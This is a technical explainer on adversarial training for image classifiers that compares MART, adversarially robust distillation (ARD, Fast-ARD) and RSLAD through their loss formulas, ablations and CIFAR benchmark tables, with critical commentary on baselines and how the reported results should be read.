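An exact attack on a misclassified image x always returns an image in some wrong class, because x is already in one. The risk is 1 if the wrong class stays the same and 2 if it changes, and it can't fall below 1 until the network classifies x correctly. So the added penalty, taken literally, discourages moves from one wrong class to another, which affect neither clean nor robust accuracy. Wang and colleagues justify the penalty by their experiment and by arguing that minimising the usual adversarial risk may be too difficult for images that the network can't classify even without an attack. Unlike TRADES, the penalty isn't motivated by a bound.

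MART replaces each of the three indicators with a smooth function.

**1[h(x') ≠ y] becomes boosted cross-entropy.** With p_k(x') for the probability of class k on the adversarial image,

BCE(y, f(x')) = −log p_y(x') − log(1 − max over k ≠ y of p_k(x'))

MART's boosted cross-entropy (BCE) loss adds a margin term to ordinary cross-entropy. The margin term grows with the probability of the most likely wrong class. In most other papers, BCE stands for binary cross-entropy, which is a different loss. For example, the predictions (0.5, 0.45, 0.05) and (0.5, 0.25, 0.25), with the correct class first, have the same cross-entropy of 0.69. The margin term is 0.60 for the first and 0.29 for the second, because the first gives a wrong class a probability of 0.45.

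The margin term doubles the gradient on the logit of the strongest wrong class, from p_k to 2p_k. The margin term never exceeds the cross-entropy term, and with two classes they are equal, so the boosted cross-entropy (BCE) is twice the cross-entropy. Wang and colleagues chose the margin term because adversarial images make the decision boundary more complicated and so require a stronger classifier. They call it a simple boost that worked well and say that other boosted losses could work too.

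**1[h(x) ≠ h(x')] becomes KL(f(x) ‖ f(x')),** as in TRADES.

MART replaces the indicator 1[h(x) ≠ y] with 1 − p_y(x). This factor is near 0 when the network classifies a clean image correctly with high confidence, and near 1 when it gives the correct class almost no probability. The factor depends only on the probability of the correct class, so it doesn't track misclassification exactly, and a correctly classified image can have a larger factor than a misclassified one. For example, an image with probability 0.4 on the right class and at most 0.3 on any other is correctly classified and has a factor of 0.6. An image with 0.45 on the right class and 0.5 on a wrong one is misclassified and has a factor of 0.55.

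The complete method, with β for the multiplier that the paper prints as λ, is

x' = the point in B(x) that maximises CE(y, f(x'))

outer loss = BCE(y, f(x')) + β · (1 − p_y(x)) · KL(f(x) ‖ f(x'))

| Training | Inner loss | Clean term | Adversarial term |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Standard adversarial | CE(y, f(x')) | none | CE(y, f(x')) |
| TRADES | KL(f(x) ‖ f(x')) | CE(y, f(x)) | β · KL(f(x) ‖ f(x')) |
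| MART | CE(y, f(x')) | none | BCE(y, f(x')) + β · (1 − p_y(x)) · KL(f(x) ‖ f(x')) |

### Where the hard label acts

Unlike TRADES, MART has no separate cross-entropy term on the clean image. It uses the hard label in the attack, in the boosted cross-entropy and in the factor 1 − p_y(x). The attack is the same as in standard adversarial training, with ten PGD steps of size ε/4.

The published algorithm differentiates the whole outer loss with respect to the weights and holds only x' fixed, so gradients flow through f(x'), f(x) and the factor 1 − p_y(x). Wang and colleagues present this as an advantage over a hard split between correctly classified and misclassified examples, such as MMA's, which can't be optimised during training.

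The gradient through the factor 1 − p_y(x) gives the clean image a weak label signal, unless the implementation treats the factor as a constant. Raising p_y(x) lowers the loss through this factor at a rate of β times the current KL divergence, so the signal vanishes when the clean and adversarial predictions agree. With β = 6, a divergence of 0.1 and p_y(x) = 0.3, the derivative of the loss with respect to p_y(x) is −0.6 through the factor, while a cross-entropy term on the clean image would contribute −3.3.

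The MART paper uses β = 6 in its ablations and β = 5 in its main comparisons. *Consistency Regularization for Adversarial Robustness* (2021), which builds on MART's loss, follows the MART paper in using β = 6.

### Stabilising a wrong prediction

MART gives the KL term the most weight where the clean prediction, which is the term's target, is wrong. For example, if the network gives a clean photograph of a dog a probability of 0.6 for cat, 0.3 for dog and 0.1 for everything else, the KL term has a weight of 6 × (1 − 0.3) = 4.2 and pulls the prediction for x' towards cat.

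The boosted cross-entropy has the opposite effect. If the clean prediction stayed fixed and the loss used plain cross-entropy on x', the minimum would be at 0.48 for cat and 0.43 for dog, so the network would still classify x' as a cat. The margin term in the boosted version is just enough to put the correct class ahead, with the minimum at 0.41 for cat and 0.50 for dog.

The margin term doesn't outweigh the KL term on every image. If an image labelled dog has a clean prediction of 0.8 for cat and 0.1 for dog, and that prediction is held fixed, the loss is lowest when the adversarial prediction is 0.58 for cat and 0.31 for dog. But the clean prediction also changes during training, because the same weights produce both predictions and the KL term moves f(x) towards f(x'). The boosted cross-entropy is moving f(x') towards dog, so p_y(x) can rise, which lowers the weight of the KL term. The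 conflict therefore lasts until the network learns the image, or throughout training if it never does.

In *A3T*, Altinisik, Messaoud and colleagues (2022) object that consistency terms reinforce correct and incorrect predictions alike, and they extend the objection to MART. They trace the problem to the attack, which raises the loss by moving x' towards the decision boundary, and possibly across it, when the image is correctly classified, but further into the wrong region when it is misclassified. For example, if a linear classifier predicts +1 when x₁ + x₂ is above 1, it misclassifies a point at (0.4, 0.4) whose true class is +1. With ε = 0.1, the attack moves that point to (0.3, 0.3), further from the boundary. Fitting such points requires large local changes to the boundary, which Altinisik and colleagues regard as a cause of overfitting.

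According to the A3T paper, MART's two terms partly cancel on misclassified images. The cross-entropy term creates very hard examples of the true class, while the KL term surrounds the image with examples of the wrong class, which neutralise the hard ones and prevent worse overfitting. A3T instead attacks the predicted class and then trains on the true label. In the linear example, it moves the point to (0.5, 0.5), which is on the boundary. The paper reports better generalisation than earlier methods, with comparable robustness.

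A3T's claimed advantage in generalisation is hard to reconcile with the idea that the attack hardly matters on misclassified images. Wang and colleagues tested that idea by replacing PGD with FGSM, a weaker attack that still moves a misclassified image away from the boundary. They didn't test an attack that moves the image back towards the boundary, and they measured only robust accuracy, not generalisation.

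### Results on CIFAR-10

Wang and colleagues compared the methods on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255. In the table, CW is an attack that uses PGD to raise the largest wrong-class logit above the correct-class logit.

| Training (ResNet-18) | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy (PGD-20) | Robust accuracy (CW) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Standard adversarial | 84.44% | 47.55% | 45.98% |
| MMA | 84.76% | 48.33% | 45.77% |
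| TRADES, β = 4 | 82.90% | 50.25% | 48.29% |
| MART, β = 5 | 83.07% | 55.57% | 54.87% |

MART leads TRADES by 5.3 points under PGD and 6.6 under CW, with almost the same clean accuracy. The TRADES figures for clean accuracy and PGD match those Zhang and colleagues published for β = 4 to the second decimal, so Wang and colleagues may have reused them instead of retraining. In that case, some of the lead could come from differences in the training recipe. The PGD test also maximises cross-entropy, as MART's training attack does, while TRADES trains against an attack that maximises KL divergence.

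The WideResNet-34-10 comparison reports results for each network at two checkpoints, the one with the highest robust accuracy and the one at the end of training. The gap between these results measures robust overfitting, the fall in robust test accuracy late in training.

| Training (WideResNet-34-10) | Clean accuracy | PGD-20, best | PGD-20, last | CW, best | CW, last |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
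| Standard adversarial | 87.30% | 52.68% | 49.31% | 50.73% | 48.47% |
| TRADES | 84.22% | 56.40% | 53.16% | 51.98% | 51.12% |
| MART | 84.17% | 58.56% | 57.39% | 54.58% | 54.53% |

MART's lead over TRADES is smaller here. Under PGD-20, it is 2.2 points at the best checkpoint and 4.2 at the last, so about half of the final lead comes from less overfitting. With 100 PGD steps, however, MART falls from 57.88% to 55.04% between the two checkpoints, slightly more than the 2.5-point drop in standard adversarial training. It's also odd that the much larger network gains three points over ResNet-18 under PGD-20 but does no better under CW, with 54.58% against 54.87%.

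On MNIST at ε = 0.3, MART had the highest robust accuracy under PGD-20 (96.48%, against 94.58% for TRADES) but the lowest clean accuracy (98.74%, against 99.25%).

To test whether MART just hides its gradients from attacks, Wang and colleagues checked that PGD succeeds more often than FGSM, and that attacks with access to the network succeed more often than attacks built on a separate network. SPSA, an attack that doesn't need gradients, did no better than PGD. These checks are sensible, but none is as strict as AutoAttack. Wang and colleagues released their code and trained networks, so others can run stronger attacks on the same weights.

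### Which parts of the loss matter

The ablations use ResNet-18 with β = 6 and 20-step PGD, and like the subset experiment they report robust accuracy only, as curves.

- Removing the factor 1 − p_y(x), or the whole KL term, lowered robust accuracy considerably. The factor helped throughout training, while the KL term mainly reduced overfitting after epoch 80.
- Replacing boosted cross-entropy with plain cross-entropy lowered robust accuracy throughout.
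- Applying boosted cross-entropy to clean images instead of adversarial ones led to severe overfitting late in training.
- Maximising the KL divergence in the attack, as TRADES does, brought no benefit.

Removing the factor changes both how the KL term weights images relative to each other and how strong the term is overall. An image with p_y(x) = 0.6 has a weight of 2.4 with the factor, but every image has a weight of 6 without it. The decline after removing the factor may therefore come partly from a KL term that is too strong overall, and a fair comparison would have lowered β at the same time.

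Wang and colleagues also applied the weighted KL term to randomly chosen shares of the training data, from none to all, and robust accuracy rose steadily with the share. This only shows that the term helps more when it covers more images. They take it as support for distinguishing misclassified from correctly classified images, but the experiment doesn't test that distinction because the images were chosen at random.

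For values of β from 0.5 to 50, MART had higher robust accuracy than TRADES and varied less. Part of this stability comes from the formula. At β = 50, an image with p_y(x) = 0.9 has a KL weight of 5 in MART and 50 in TRADES. The same β therefore constrains MART much less, so comparing the two methods at equal β doesn't compare them at equal regularisation.

### MART with unlabelled images

The semi-supervised version is robust self-training with the MART loss in place of the TRADES loss. UAT++ is a similar method from 2019 that uses cross-entropy on x' and an unweighted KL term. All robust accuracies in the table are measured against 20-step attacks.

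| Training | Network | Unlabelled images | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| UAT++ | WideResNet-34-8 | 100,000 | 86.04% | 59.41% |
| Robust self-training, TRADES | WideResNet-34-8 | 100,000 | 88.24% | 59.60% |
| MART | WideResNet-34-8 | 100,000 | 86.68% | 61.88% |
| UAT++ | WideResNet-28-10 | 500,000 | 86.21% | 62.76% |
| Robust self-training, TRADES | WideResNet-28-10 | 500,000 | 89.70% | 63.10% |
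| MART | WideResNet-28-10 | 500,000 | 86.30% | 65.04% |

With 500,000 unlabelled images, MART again has the highest robust accuracy, 1.9 points above robust self-training, but this time its clean accuracy is 3.4 points lower. A plausible cause is that MART's loss has no cross-entropy term on the clean image. UAT++ also lacks this term and has similarly low clean accuracy.

Wrong pseudo-labels may add to the harm. If the network classifies an unlabelled image correctly but the pseudo-label is wrong, p_y(x) is low and MART treats the image as misclassified. The KL term stabilises a correct prediction, which is harmless, but the boosted cross-entropy pushes the prediction for x' towards the wrong class.

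## How does ARD transfer robustness from a teacher network?

TRADES and MART take their soft target from the network they are training, so the target is poor early in training and on images the network never learns. Adversarially Robust Distillation (ARD) takes its soft target from a teacher that has already finished adversarial training. Goldblum, Fowl and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarially Robust Distillation*, wanted robust networks small enough for a phone. The student they usually train, MobileNetV2, has about 2.3 million weights, compared with 11.2 million for ResNet-18 and 46.2 million for WideResNet-34-10. MobileNetV2 needs about 1.4% of the WideResNet's arithmetic to classify an image.

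### Distillation on clean images alone

Goldblum and colleagues first tried ordinary distillation, with no attack during training. The student minimises KL(T^τ(x) ‖ S^τ(x)) on clean images, without hard labels. If this worked, one compute-intensive run of adversarial training would be enough to produce any number of robust students that take little compute to train. Robust accuracy in the table is measured against 20-step PGD on CIFAR-10.

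| Teacher | Teacher: clean / robust | Student | Student: clean / robust |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ResNet-18, natural | 94.75% / 0.0% | MobileNetV2 | 93.53% / 0.0% |
| ResNet-18, standard adversarial | 76.54% / 44.46% | ResNet-18 | 76.13% / 40.13% |
| ResNet-18, standard adversarial | 76.54% / 44.46% | MobileNetV2 | 76.86% / 38.21% |
| WideResNet-34-10, standard adversarial | 84.41% / 45.75% | MobileNetV2 | 92.49% / 5.46% |
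| WideResNet-34-10, TRADES | 84.92% / 56.61% | MobileNetV2 | 85.60% / 21.69% |

With the robust ResNet-18 as teacher, MobileNetV2 reaches 38.21% robust accuracy without training on any adversarial images. The TRADES WideResNet is 12 points more robust than the ResNet-18, but its student is 16.5 points less robust than the ResNet-18's student. The other WideResNet's student trained only on its teacher's outputs, yet its clean accuracy is eight points higher than the teacher's, and it looks much like a naturally trained network. This is plausibly because the large teacher fits its training images so closely that its outputs on them are almost hard labels.

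Clean-image distillation can fail to transfer robustness because it compares the two networks only at the clean image x. Suppose both produce the same logits at x, with the correct class 3 above the next highest, so the distillation loss is zero. If a perturbation reduces this lead by 0.2 per 1/255 in the teacher and by 0.5 in the student, then at ε = 8/255 the teacher's lead is still 1.4, but the student's is −1 and its prediction is wrong.

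Comparing the student with the teacher on more inputs improves the student's robustness. Without data augmentation, the MobileNetV2 student had 32.05% robust accuracy, and random crops and flips raised this to 38.21%. Adding adversarial examples made against the teacher raised it only to 38.33%, perhaps because those images exploit the teacher's weaknesses rather than the student's.

In *How and When Adversarial Robustness Transfers in Knowledge Distillation?*, Shao, Yi and colleagues (2021) add a penalty on the difference between the student's and the teacher's loss gradients with respect to the image. They prove that a student that reaches zero loss with this penalty is at least as robust as its teacher, provided both networks are linear throughout the region where the teacher is robust. In practice the loss never reaches zero, but the penalty raised a MobileNetV2 student's accuracy under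 20-step PGD from 5.97% to 17.81% when the teacher was a WideResNet trained with TRADES.

That is still below the 21.69% that Goldblum and colleagues got from the same kind of teacher and student without the penalty. The experiments differ in several ways, but it probably matters a lot that Shao and colleagues gave the hard label half the weight in the loss, while Goldblum and colleagues gave it none.

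### The ARD loss and algorithm

ARD keeps the teacher's clean prediction as the target but gives the student the adversarial image:

x' = the point in B(x) that maximises CE(y, S(x'))

outer loss = α · τ² · KL(T^τ(x) ‖ S^τ(x')) + (1 − α) · CE(y, S(x))

Melis and colleagues describe ARD as the first method to distil from an adversarially trained teacher in this way. Goldblum and colleagues present it as the distillation counterpart of standard adversarial training. ARD replaces the hard label, which standard training uses as the target everywhere in the ε-ball, with the teacher's output at the centre of the ball.

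| Training | Inner loss | Clean term | Adversarial term |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| TRADES | KL(f(x) ‖ f(x')) | CE(y, f(x)) | β · KL(f(x) ‖ f(x')) |
| ARD | CE(y, S(x')) | (1 − α) · CE(y, S(x)) | α · τ² · KL(T^τ(x) ‖ S^τ(x')) |
| ARD, default α = 1 | CE(y, S(x')) | none | τ² · KL(T^τ(x) ‖ S^τ(x')) |

The default is α = 1, which removes the hard label from the outer loss. The label is then used only in the attack, where PGD moves the image away from the labeled class. TRADES needs its cross-entropy term to rule out a network that gives every image the same output. In ARD, a student that did this would have a high loss even without a cross-entropy term, because the teacher's outputs are fixed and differ from image to image.

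The student also learns the teacher's mistakes. If the teacher classifies a dog as a cat, the update trains the student to predict cat on x', and with α = 1 nothing in the outer loss corrects this.

Training on CIFAR-10 goes as follows:

1. Run the teacher on the clean training images and store its logits.
2. For each image in a batch, start from a random point in the ball of ε = 8/255 and take ten PGD steps of size 2/255 that raise the student's cross-entropy to the hard label.
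3. Compute the KL divergence between the teacher's stored output for x and the student's output for x', both at τ = 30.
4. Update the student's weights, and leave the teacher unchanged.

Step 1 is possible because the teacher never receives the adversarial example x', which changes whenever the student's weights are updated. Storing the logits avoids repeated forward passes through a teacher with 20 times as many weights as the student. But training uses random crops and flips, so logits must be stored for every version of each image that training may use.

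A temperature of 30 makes the targets almost flat. Logits of (4, 1, 0) give probabilities of about (0.94, 0.05, 0.02) at τ = 1 and (0.36, 0.33, 0.31) at τ = 30. The factor τ² = 900 makes up for the smaller gradients. When τ is large compared with the logits, the softmax is nearly linear. With K classes and both sets of logits shifted to have mean zero, which doesn't change the probabilities, the adversarial term becomes

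τ² · KL(T^τ(x) ‖ S^τ(x')) ≈ (1 / 2K) · ‖z_T(x) − z_S(x')‖²

At a temperature of τ = 30, ARD is close to adversarial logit pairing with the teacher's logits in place of the student's own clean logits. The student can't reduce the distance between its logits and the teacher's by shrinking its own toward zero, because the teacher's logits don't shrink with them.

### Loss variants that Goldblum and colleagues rejected

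Goldblum and colleagues tried four changes to the loss and describe the results without giving figures:

- Adding a KL term between teacher and student on the clean image raised clean accuracy slightly and sharply lowered robust accuracy.
- Adding CE(y, S(x')), the loss of standard adversarial training, lowered robust accuracy. They call this term redundant next to the KL term.
- Using the teacher's prediction on x' as the target, instead of its prediction on x, lowered both accuracies. It also requires running the teacher at every step.
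- Maximising KL divergence in the attack lowered clean accuracy without raising robust accuracy, whereas Zi and colleagues later found that a KL attack helps.

Later measurements fit the third result. Zhu, Yao and colleagues (2021) measured the share of adversarial images made against a student that its teacher classified correctly, in *Reliable Adversarial Distillation with Unreliable Teachers*. That share fell during training, as the student became more robust and its adversarial images became harder. A target taken from x' therefore gets worse over time, while ARD's target, taken from x, stays the same.

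### α and τ

The table shows how α affects MobileNetV2 students trained using ARD with the TRADES WideResNet as teacher, and using clean-image distillation with the ResNet-18 as teacher.

| α | ARD: clean / robust (PGD-20) | Clean images only: clean / robust (PGD-20) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1.00 | 82.63% / 50.42% | 76.86% / 38.21% |
| 0.95 | 84.70% / 46.28% | 91.58% / 9.65% |
| 0.90 | 86.58% / 41.16% | 92.34% / 7.96% |
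| 0.70 | 90.57% / 25.18% | 92.33% / 7.54% |
| 0.50 | 83.00% / 13.09% | 92.14% / 2.73% |

Lowering α from 1 to 0.95 in ARD raises clean accuracy by 2.1 points and lowers robust accuracy by 4.1 points. In clean-image distillation, the same change removes three quarters of the robust accuracy because nothing else in that method counteracts the hard label on clean images. The clean accuracy of 83.00% in the last row does not fit the trend and may come from a failed run or a misprint.

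The hard label's large effect is surprising given its 5% weight, but a detail of the code may partly explain it. In their code notes, Zi and colleagues warn that PyTorch's default KL function also divides the loss by the number of classes, and they name this as an issue for ARD too. If the ARD experiments used that default, α = 0.95 on CIFAR-10 weighted the KL and cross-entropy terms about 2 to 1 instead of 19 to 1. On CIFAR-100, where the division is by 100, the same α would give the KL term even less weight.

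The results of Zhu and colleagues also suggest that the effect of α varies between set-ups. They added a clean cross-entropy term to ARD with the same weight as the KL term, which corresponds to α = 0.5. With a ResNet-18 student and τ = 1, clean accuracy rose from 83.13% to 85.94%. Robust accuracy under 20-step PGD fell by 2.8 points, from 51.36% to 48.58%, compared with a 37-point fall in Goldblum and colleagues' results.

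Goldblum and colleagues recommend shortening the attack during training as another way to trade robustness for clean accuracy. Using four PGD steps instead of ten reduced training time and gave 84.28% clean and 46.49% robust accuracy, almost the same as with α = 0.95.

The temperature τ has little effect on ARD's robust accuracy, which was 49.57%, 48.77%, 48.93%, 50.42% and 48.97% at τ = 1, 5, 10, 30 and 50. The default of 30 did best, but there is no trend, and the 1.6-point spread could be partly noise. Zhu and colleagues found a slight decline at higher temperatures, from 51.36% at τ = 1 to 50.15% at τ = 100. They also got 55.81% at τ = 0.1, but they report only PGD accuracy for this comparison, and a gain that large needs to be checked with AutoAttack.

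### Results for small students

| Training (MobileNetV2) | Dataset | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy (PGD-20) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Standard adversarial | CIFAR-10 | 80.50% | 46.90% |
| TRADES | CIFAR-10 | 83.59% | 44.79% |
| ARD, α = 1 | CIFAR-10 | 82.63% | 50.42% |
| ARD, α = 0.95 | CIFAR-10 | 84.70% | 46.28% |
| Standard adversarial | CIFAR-100 | 55.62% | 22.80% |
| ARD, α = 0.93 | CIFAR-100 | 55.47% | 27.64% |

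On CIFAR-10, ARD has higher clean and robust accuracy than standard adversarial training at α = 1, and higher than TRADES at α = 0.95. On CIFAR-100, it gains 4.8 points of robust accuracy at almost the same clean accuracy, and comes within a point of its WideResNet teacher's 28.36% robust accuracy. Distilling from that teacher on clean images reached only 25.54% clean and 1.30% robust accuracy at α = 1.

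ARD with α = 1 also beat standard adversarial training on CIFAR-10 under every other attack that Goldblum and colleagues tried, all of which use gradients. Its robust accuracy was 49.98% against 46.51% under 1,000-step PGD, and 50.30% against 46.79% under 20-step PGD with 100 random restarts.

The baselines were weak, though. Zi and colleagues repeated the comparison with the published code and a TRADES WideResNet-34-10 as teacher. Under the same kind of PGD attack, MobileNetV2 reached 50.10% accuracy with standard adversarial training and 50.86% with ARD. ARD's lead shrank from 3.5 points to 0.8, almost entirely because the baseline improved. Under AutoAttack, ARD led by 2.0 points, with 48.34% against 46.32%.

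The pattern is the same on CIFAR-100. Using a larger and more robust teacher, Zi and colleagues measured robust accuracy under PGD of 29.13% for ARD and 28.33% for standard adversarial training. Under AutoAttack, the figures were 25.53% and 24.71%. ARD's clean accuracy was also 3 points higher. ARD therefore improves the robust accuracy of small students by one or two points, rather than four or five.

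Shao and colleagues report that ARD didn't converge on ImageNet in their 50-epoch setting. They gave the hard label half the weight in their other distillation runs, so their result may be weak evidence of how ARD behaves at its default α.

### Fast-ARD

ARD takes as long as standard adversarial training, about 41 hours on one graphics card for MobileNetV2 on CIFAR-10, while distillation on clean images takes about 5 hours. Fast-ARD shortens training with a method called free adversarial training, which uses each batch m times in a row. Each time, a single backward pass computes the gradients for both the image and the weights, which are then used to update the perturbation and the network together. Dividing the number of epochs by m keeps the number of weight updates the same.

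With m = 4, Fast-ARD took 5.15 hours and reached 83.51% clean and 37.07% robust accuracy. Free adversarial training without a teacher reached 82.63% and 23.13%. Clean-image distillation from the ResNet-18 reached a higher robust accuracy than Fast-ARD, 38.21%, but its clean accuracy was 6.7 points lower. This result contradicts Goldblum and colleagues' own claim that Fast-ARD gives a more robust MobileNetV2 than any of their clean-image distillation runs in the same time.

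### Can a student beat its teacher?

Goldblum and colleagues found that some ARD students were more robust than their teachers, even when both had the same architecture. A ResNet-18 teacher had 44.46% robust accuracy, and the ResNet-18 student trained from it reached 51.21%.

That teacher was unusually poor. Its clean accuracy of 76.54% is below the 80.50% of the adversarially trained MobileNetV2, which has a fifth as many weights. Zi and colleagues used standard adversarial training to get a ResNet-18 to 83.38% clean accuracy. Its robust accuracy was 49.11% under PGD with the settings of Mądry and colleagues, and 51.11% with those of the TRADES paper. Most of the seven-point gain therefore only makes up for the teacher's poor training.

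Zhu and colleagues provide a better test, with stronger teachers and students of the same architecture. They used ARD as a baseline for their own method, which relies less on the teacher when the teacher fails on the student's adversarial images.

| Network and teacher's training | Teacher: clean / PGD-20 | ARD student: clean / PGD-20 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ResNet-18, standard (Goldblum and colleagues) | 76.54% / 44.46% | 79.49% / 51.21% |
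| MobileNetV2, standard (Goldblum and colleagues) | 80.50% / 46.90% | 81.22% / 47.95% |
| ResNet-18, standard (Zhu and colleagues) | 83.06% / 50.21% | 83.13% / 51.36% |
| ResNet-18, TRADES (Zhu and colleagues) | 81.26% / 52.98% | 81.50% / 53.38% |
| WideResNet-34-10, standard (Zhu and colleagues) | 85.24% / 53.36% | 83.39% / 54.06% |
| WideResNet-34-10, TRADES (Zhu and colleagues) | 82.90% / 55.50% | 83.60% / 55.32% |

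With a competent standard teacher, the gain is about one point. It holds under AutoAttack for ResNet-18, where robust accuracy rose from 46.70% to 48.05%. With a TRADES teacher, the gain under AutoAttack is 0.45 points for ResNet-18 and a negligible 0.08 for the WideResNet. A student can thus beat its teacher, but mostly when the teacher's training left room for improvement, and doing so requires training twice.

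It is also hard to tell how much of an ARD student's robustness comes from the teacher. A MobileNetV2 student reached 50.22% robust accuracy with the weak ResNet-18 as its teacher. Switching to the TRADES WideResNet, which is 12 points more robust, raised this only to 50.42%, though clean accuracy rose from 79.47% to 82.63%. Even a MobileNetV2 taught by a naturally trained ResNet-18, which has no robustness, reached 44.61%. Most of that student's robust accuracy must come from training on its own adversarial images.

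A more robust teacher doesn't reliably help in later methods of this kind either. *Sample-wise Adaptive Weighting for Transfer Consistency in Adversarial Distillation* (2025) reports that some of the most robust teachers available produce weak students. *Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation* (2026) attributes this to teachers that are confident on images the student can't learn.

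## What does RSLAD change by removing hard labels?

By default, ARD uses the dataset's hard labels only in the attack. Robust Soft Label Adversarial Distillation (RSLAD) removes them from the attack too, so the student trains without hard labels. Zi and colleagues developed RSLAD by rewriting standard adversarial training, TRADES, MART and ARD as forms of distillation. They noticed that the more robust methods rely more on the predictions of an adversarially trained network, which they call robust soft labels. They argue that a hard label loses part of what a robust teacher has learned because it reduces the teacher's probabilities to a single class.

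### The loss and one training step

RSLAD uses the teacher's prediction on the clean image as the target in all three slots:

x' = the point in B(x) that maximises KL(T(x) ‖ S(x'))

outer loss = (1 − α) · KL(T(x) ‖ S(x)) + α · KL(T(x) ‖ S(x'))

| Training | Inner loss | Clean term | Adversarial term |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ARD, default α = 1 | CE(y, S(x')) | none | τ² · KL(T^τ(x) ‖ S^τ(x')) |
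| RSLAD | KL(T(x) ‖ S(x')) | (1 − α) · KL(T(x) ‖ S(x)) | α · KL(T(x) ‖ S(x')) |

The paper's equation for the full method has S(x) instead of S(x') in the attack. This must be a misprint, because otherwise the attack would maximise a quantity that doesn't depend on x'. The paper's table of losses has S(x').

One training step on CIFAR-10 goes as follows:

1. Run the teacher on the clean image to get T(x).
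2. Set x' to x plus random noise of size 0.001.
3. Take ten PGD steps of size 2/255 that raise KL(T(x) ‖ S(x')), projecting back into the ball of ε = 8/255 after each.
4. Run the student on x and x', compute the outer loss and update the student's weights. The teacher doesn't change.

None of these steps uses the label y. It affects the student only through the teacher, a WideResNet-34-10 trained with TRADES, whose loss includes cross-entropy with the hard label on clean examples. Zi and colleagues also need labels to pick the checkpoint with the highest robust accuracy, but this choice hardly matters for RSLAD, since the best checkpoint has 51.49% accuracy under AutoAttack and the last one has 51.32%.

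Since T(x) is fixed, RSLAD is equivalent to the older mixed training on clean and adversarial images, with T(x) in place of y and a weight on each term. The PyTorch detail that may have distorted ARD's α doesn't change the balance between RSLAD's terms, because both are KL divergences and shrink equally. It does make the whole loss ten times smaller on CIFAR-100 than on CIFAR-10, so Zi and colleagues multiply the CIFAR-100 loss by ten.

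RSLAD fixes the temperature at τ = 1 because Zi and colleagues found that robust soft labels made a temperature parameter unnecessary. This makes sense, since an adversarially trained teacher already spreads its probability across classes more than a naturally trained one.

Changing the attack's target also changes which points in the ball the attack finds. A hard-label attack always lowers the student's probability for the correct class, whereas RSLAD's attack moves the student's prediction away from the teacher's, which can raise that probability. Suppose the teacher gives a photograph of a cat probabilities of 0.5 for cat, 0.4 for dog and 0.1 for everything else, while the student gives 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. The gradient of the KL divergence with respect to the student's logits is S − T, or (0.2, −0.2, 0). The first PGD step therefore makes the student more confident in cat, and the weight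 update then reduces that confidence. So RSLAD can train on points where the student is overconfident as well as on points where it is close to an error.

### The ablation against ARD

Zi and colleagues combined RSLAD's attack and outer loss with those of ARD to see which part of RSLAD matters. They trained ResNet-18 students from the same teacher, and trained ARD for 300 epochs, the same as RSLAD. One PGD column uses the attack settings of Mądry and colleagues, and the other uses those of the TRADES paper.

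| Outer loss | Attack | Clean accuracy | PGD-20 (Mądry) | PGD-20 (TRADES) | AutoAttack |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ARD | ARD | 84.40% | 52.36% | 54.49% | 49.70% |
| ARD | RSLAD | 84.70% | 52.99% | 54.84% | 50.35% |
| RSLAD | ARD | 84.44% | 53.10% | 55.01% | 49.94% |
| RSLAD | RSLAD | 83.38% | 54.24% | 55.94% | 51.49% |

Zi and colleagues conclude that the training attack has more effect than the outer loss. Under AutoAttack, the training attack does have the larger effect, by 0.41 points, but the outer loss has the larger effect under both versions of PGD, by 0.11 and 0.17 points, and under the CW attack, by 0.06. AutoAttack is the stricter test, so its result deserves more weight. But the paper doesn't report the spread over repeated runs, and the ±0.33 that Zhang and colleagues report for one of their ResNet-18 networks suggests that 0.41 points could be noise.

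Changing both the attack and the outer loss adds 1.79 points of robust accuracy under AutoAttack, about twice the sum of the gains from changing only the attack (0.65) and only the outer loss (0.24). This is probably because only the full method uses the same divergence to attack and to train. For instance, when RSLAD's attack is combined with ARD's outer loss, the attack raises a divergence at τ = 1 while the update lowers one at τ = 30. Changing both also lowers clean accuracy by one point, which neither change does by itself.

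The ablation also gives a rough estimate of how much removing the hard label helps. Zi and colleagues say they followed ARD's original settings, which presumably means α = 1. If so, ARD with RSLAD's attack already uses no hard label, but it gains only 0.65 of the 1.79 points. The other 1.14 come from adding the clean KL term and lowering the temperature, neither of which removes a label. If the outer loss changes first, replacing the label in the attack adds 1.55 points. So removing the label accounts for between about a third and most of the gain, depending on which change is made first.

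### The weight α and equal training time

In an appendix, Zi and colleagues vary the ratio of the adversarial term to the clean term from 1:10 to 10:1. Robust accuracy under 20-step PGD rises quickly until the ratio reaches 1:1, then stays around 55.9%. It peaks at 55.94% when the ratio is 5:1 (α = 5/6). The main results report the same accuracy, so the main experiments evidently used this α. Zi and colleagues measured these accuracies on the test set, but accuracy varies so little from 1:1 upward that choosing α this way can't have raised the reported accuracy much.

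RSLAD is much less sensitive to α than ARD. At α = 0.5, RSLAD has reached its plateau, whereas ARD is clearly less robust than at α = 1. The difference comes from the clean term, which pulls the student towards the hard label in ARD, but in RSLAD towards the same T(x) that the adversarial term uses. The appendix doesn't report clean accuracy for the different values, so it doesn't show whether α trades clean accuracy for robustness beyond 1:1.

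Goldblum and colleagues rejected a clean KL term because it sharply lowered ARD's robust accuracy. But in the ablation, RSLAD's outer loss, which includes this term, scores slightly higher than ARD's under every attack in the table when both are trained with ARD's attack. RSLAD gives the term only a sixth of the total weight, and Goldblum and colleagues don't say what weight they used.

In the original comparison, RSLAD trained for 300 epochs, while standard adversarial training and TRADES trained for 100 and ARD for 200. Because this gave RSLAD an advantage, Zi and colleagues retrained the others for 300 epochs. They included introspective adversarial distillation (IAD), Zhu and colleagues' method, which relies less on the teacher where the teacher fails.

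| Training, 300 epochs | Clean, best checkpoint | AutoAttack, best | AutoAttack, last |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Standard adversarial | 83.96% | 44.73% | 40.99% |
| TRADES | 82.06% | 49.50% | 47.59% |
| ARD | 84.40% | 49.70% | 48.72% |
| IAD | 83.68% | 49.54% | 48.60% |
| RSLAD | 83.38% | 51.49% | 51.32% |

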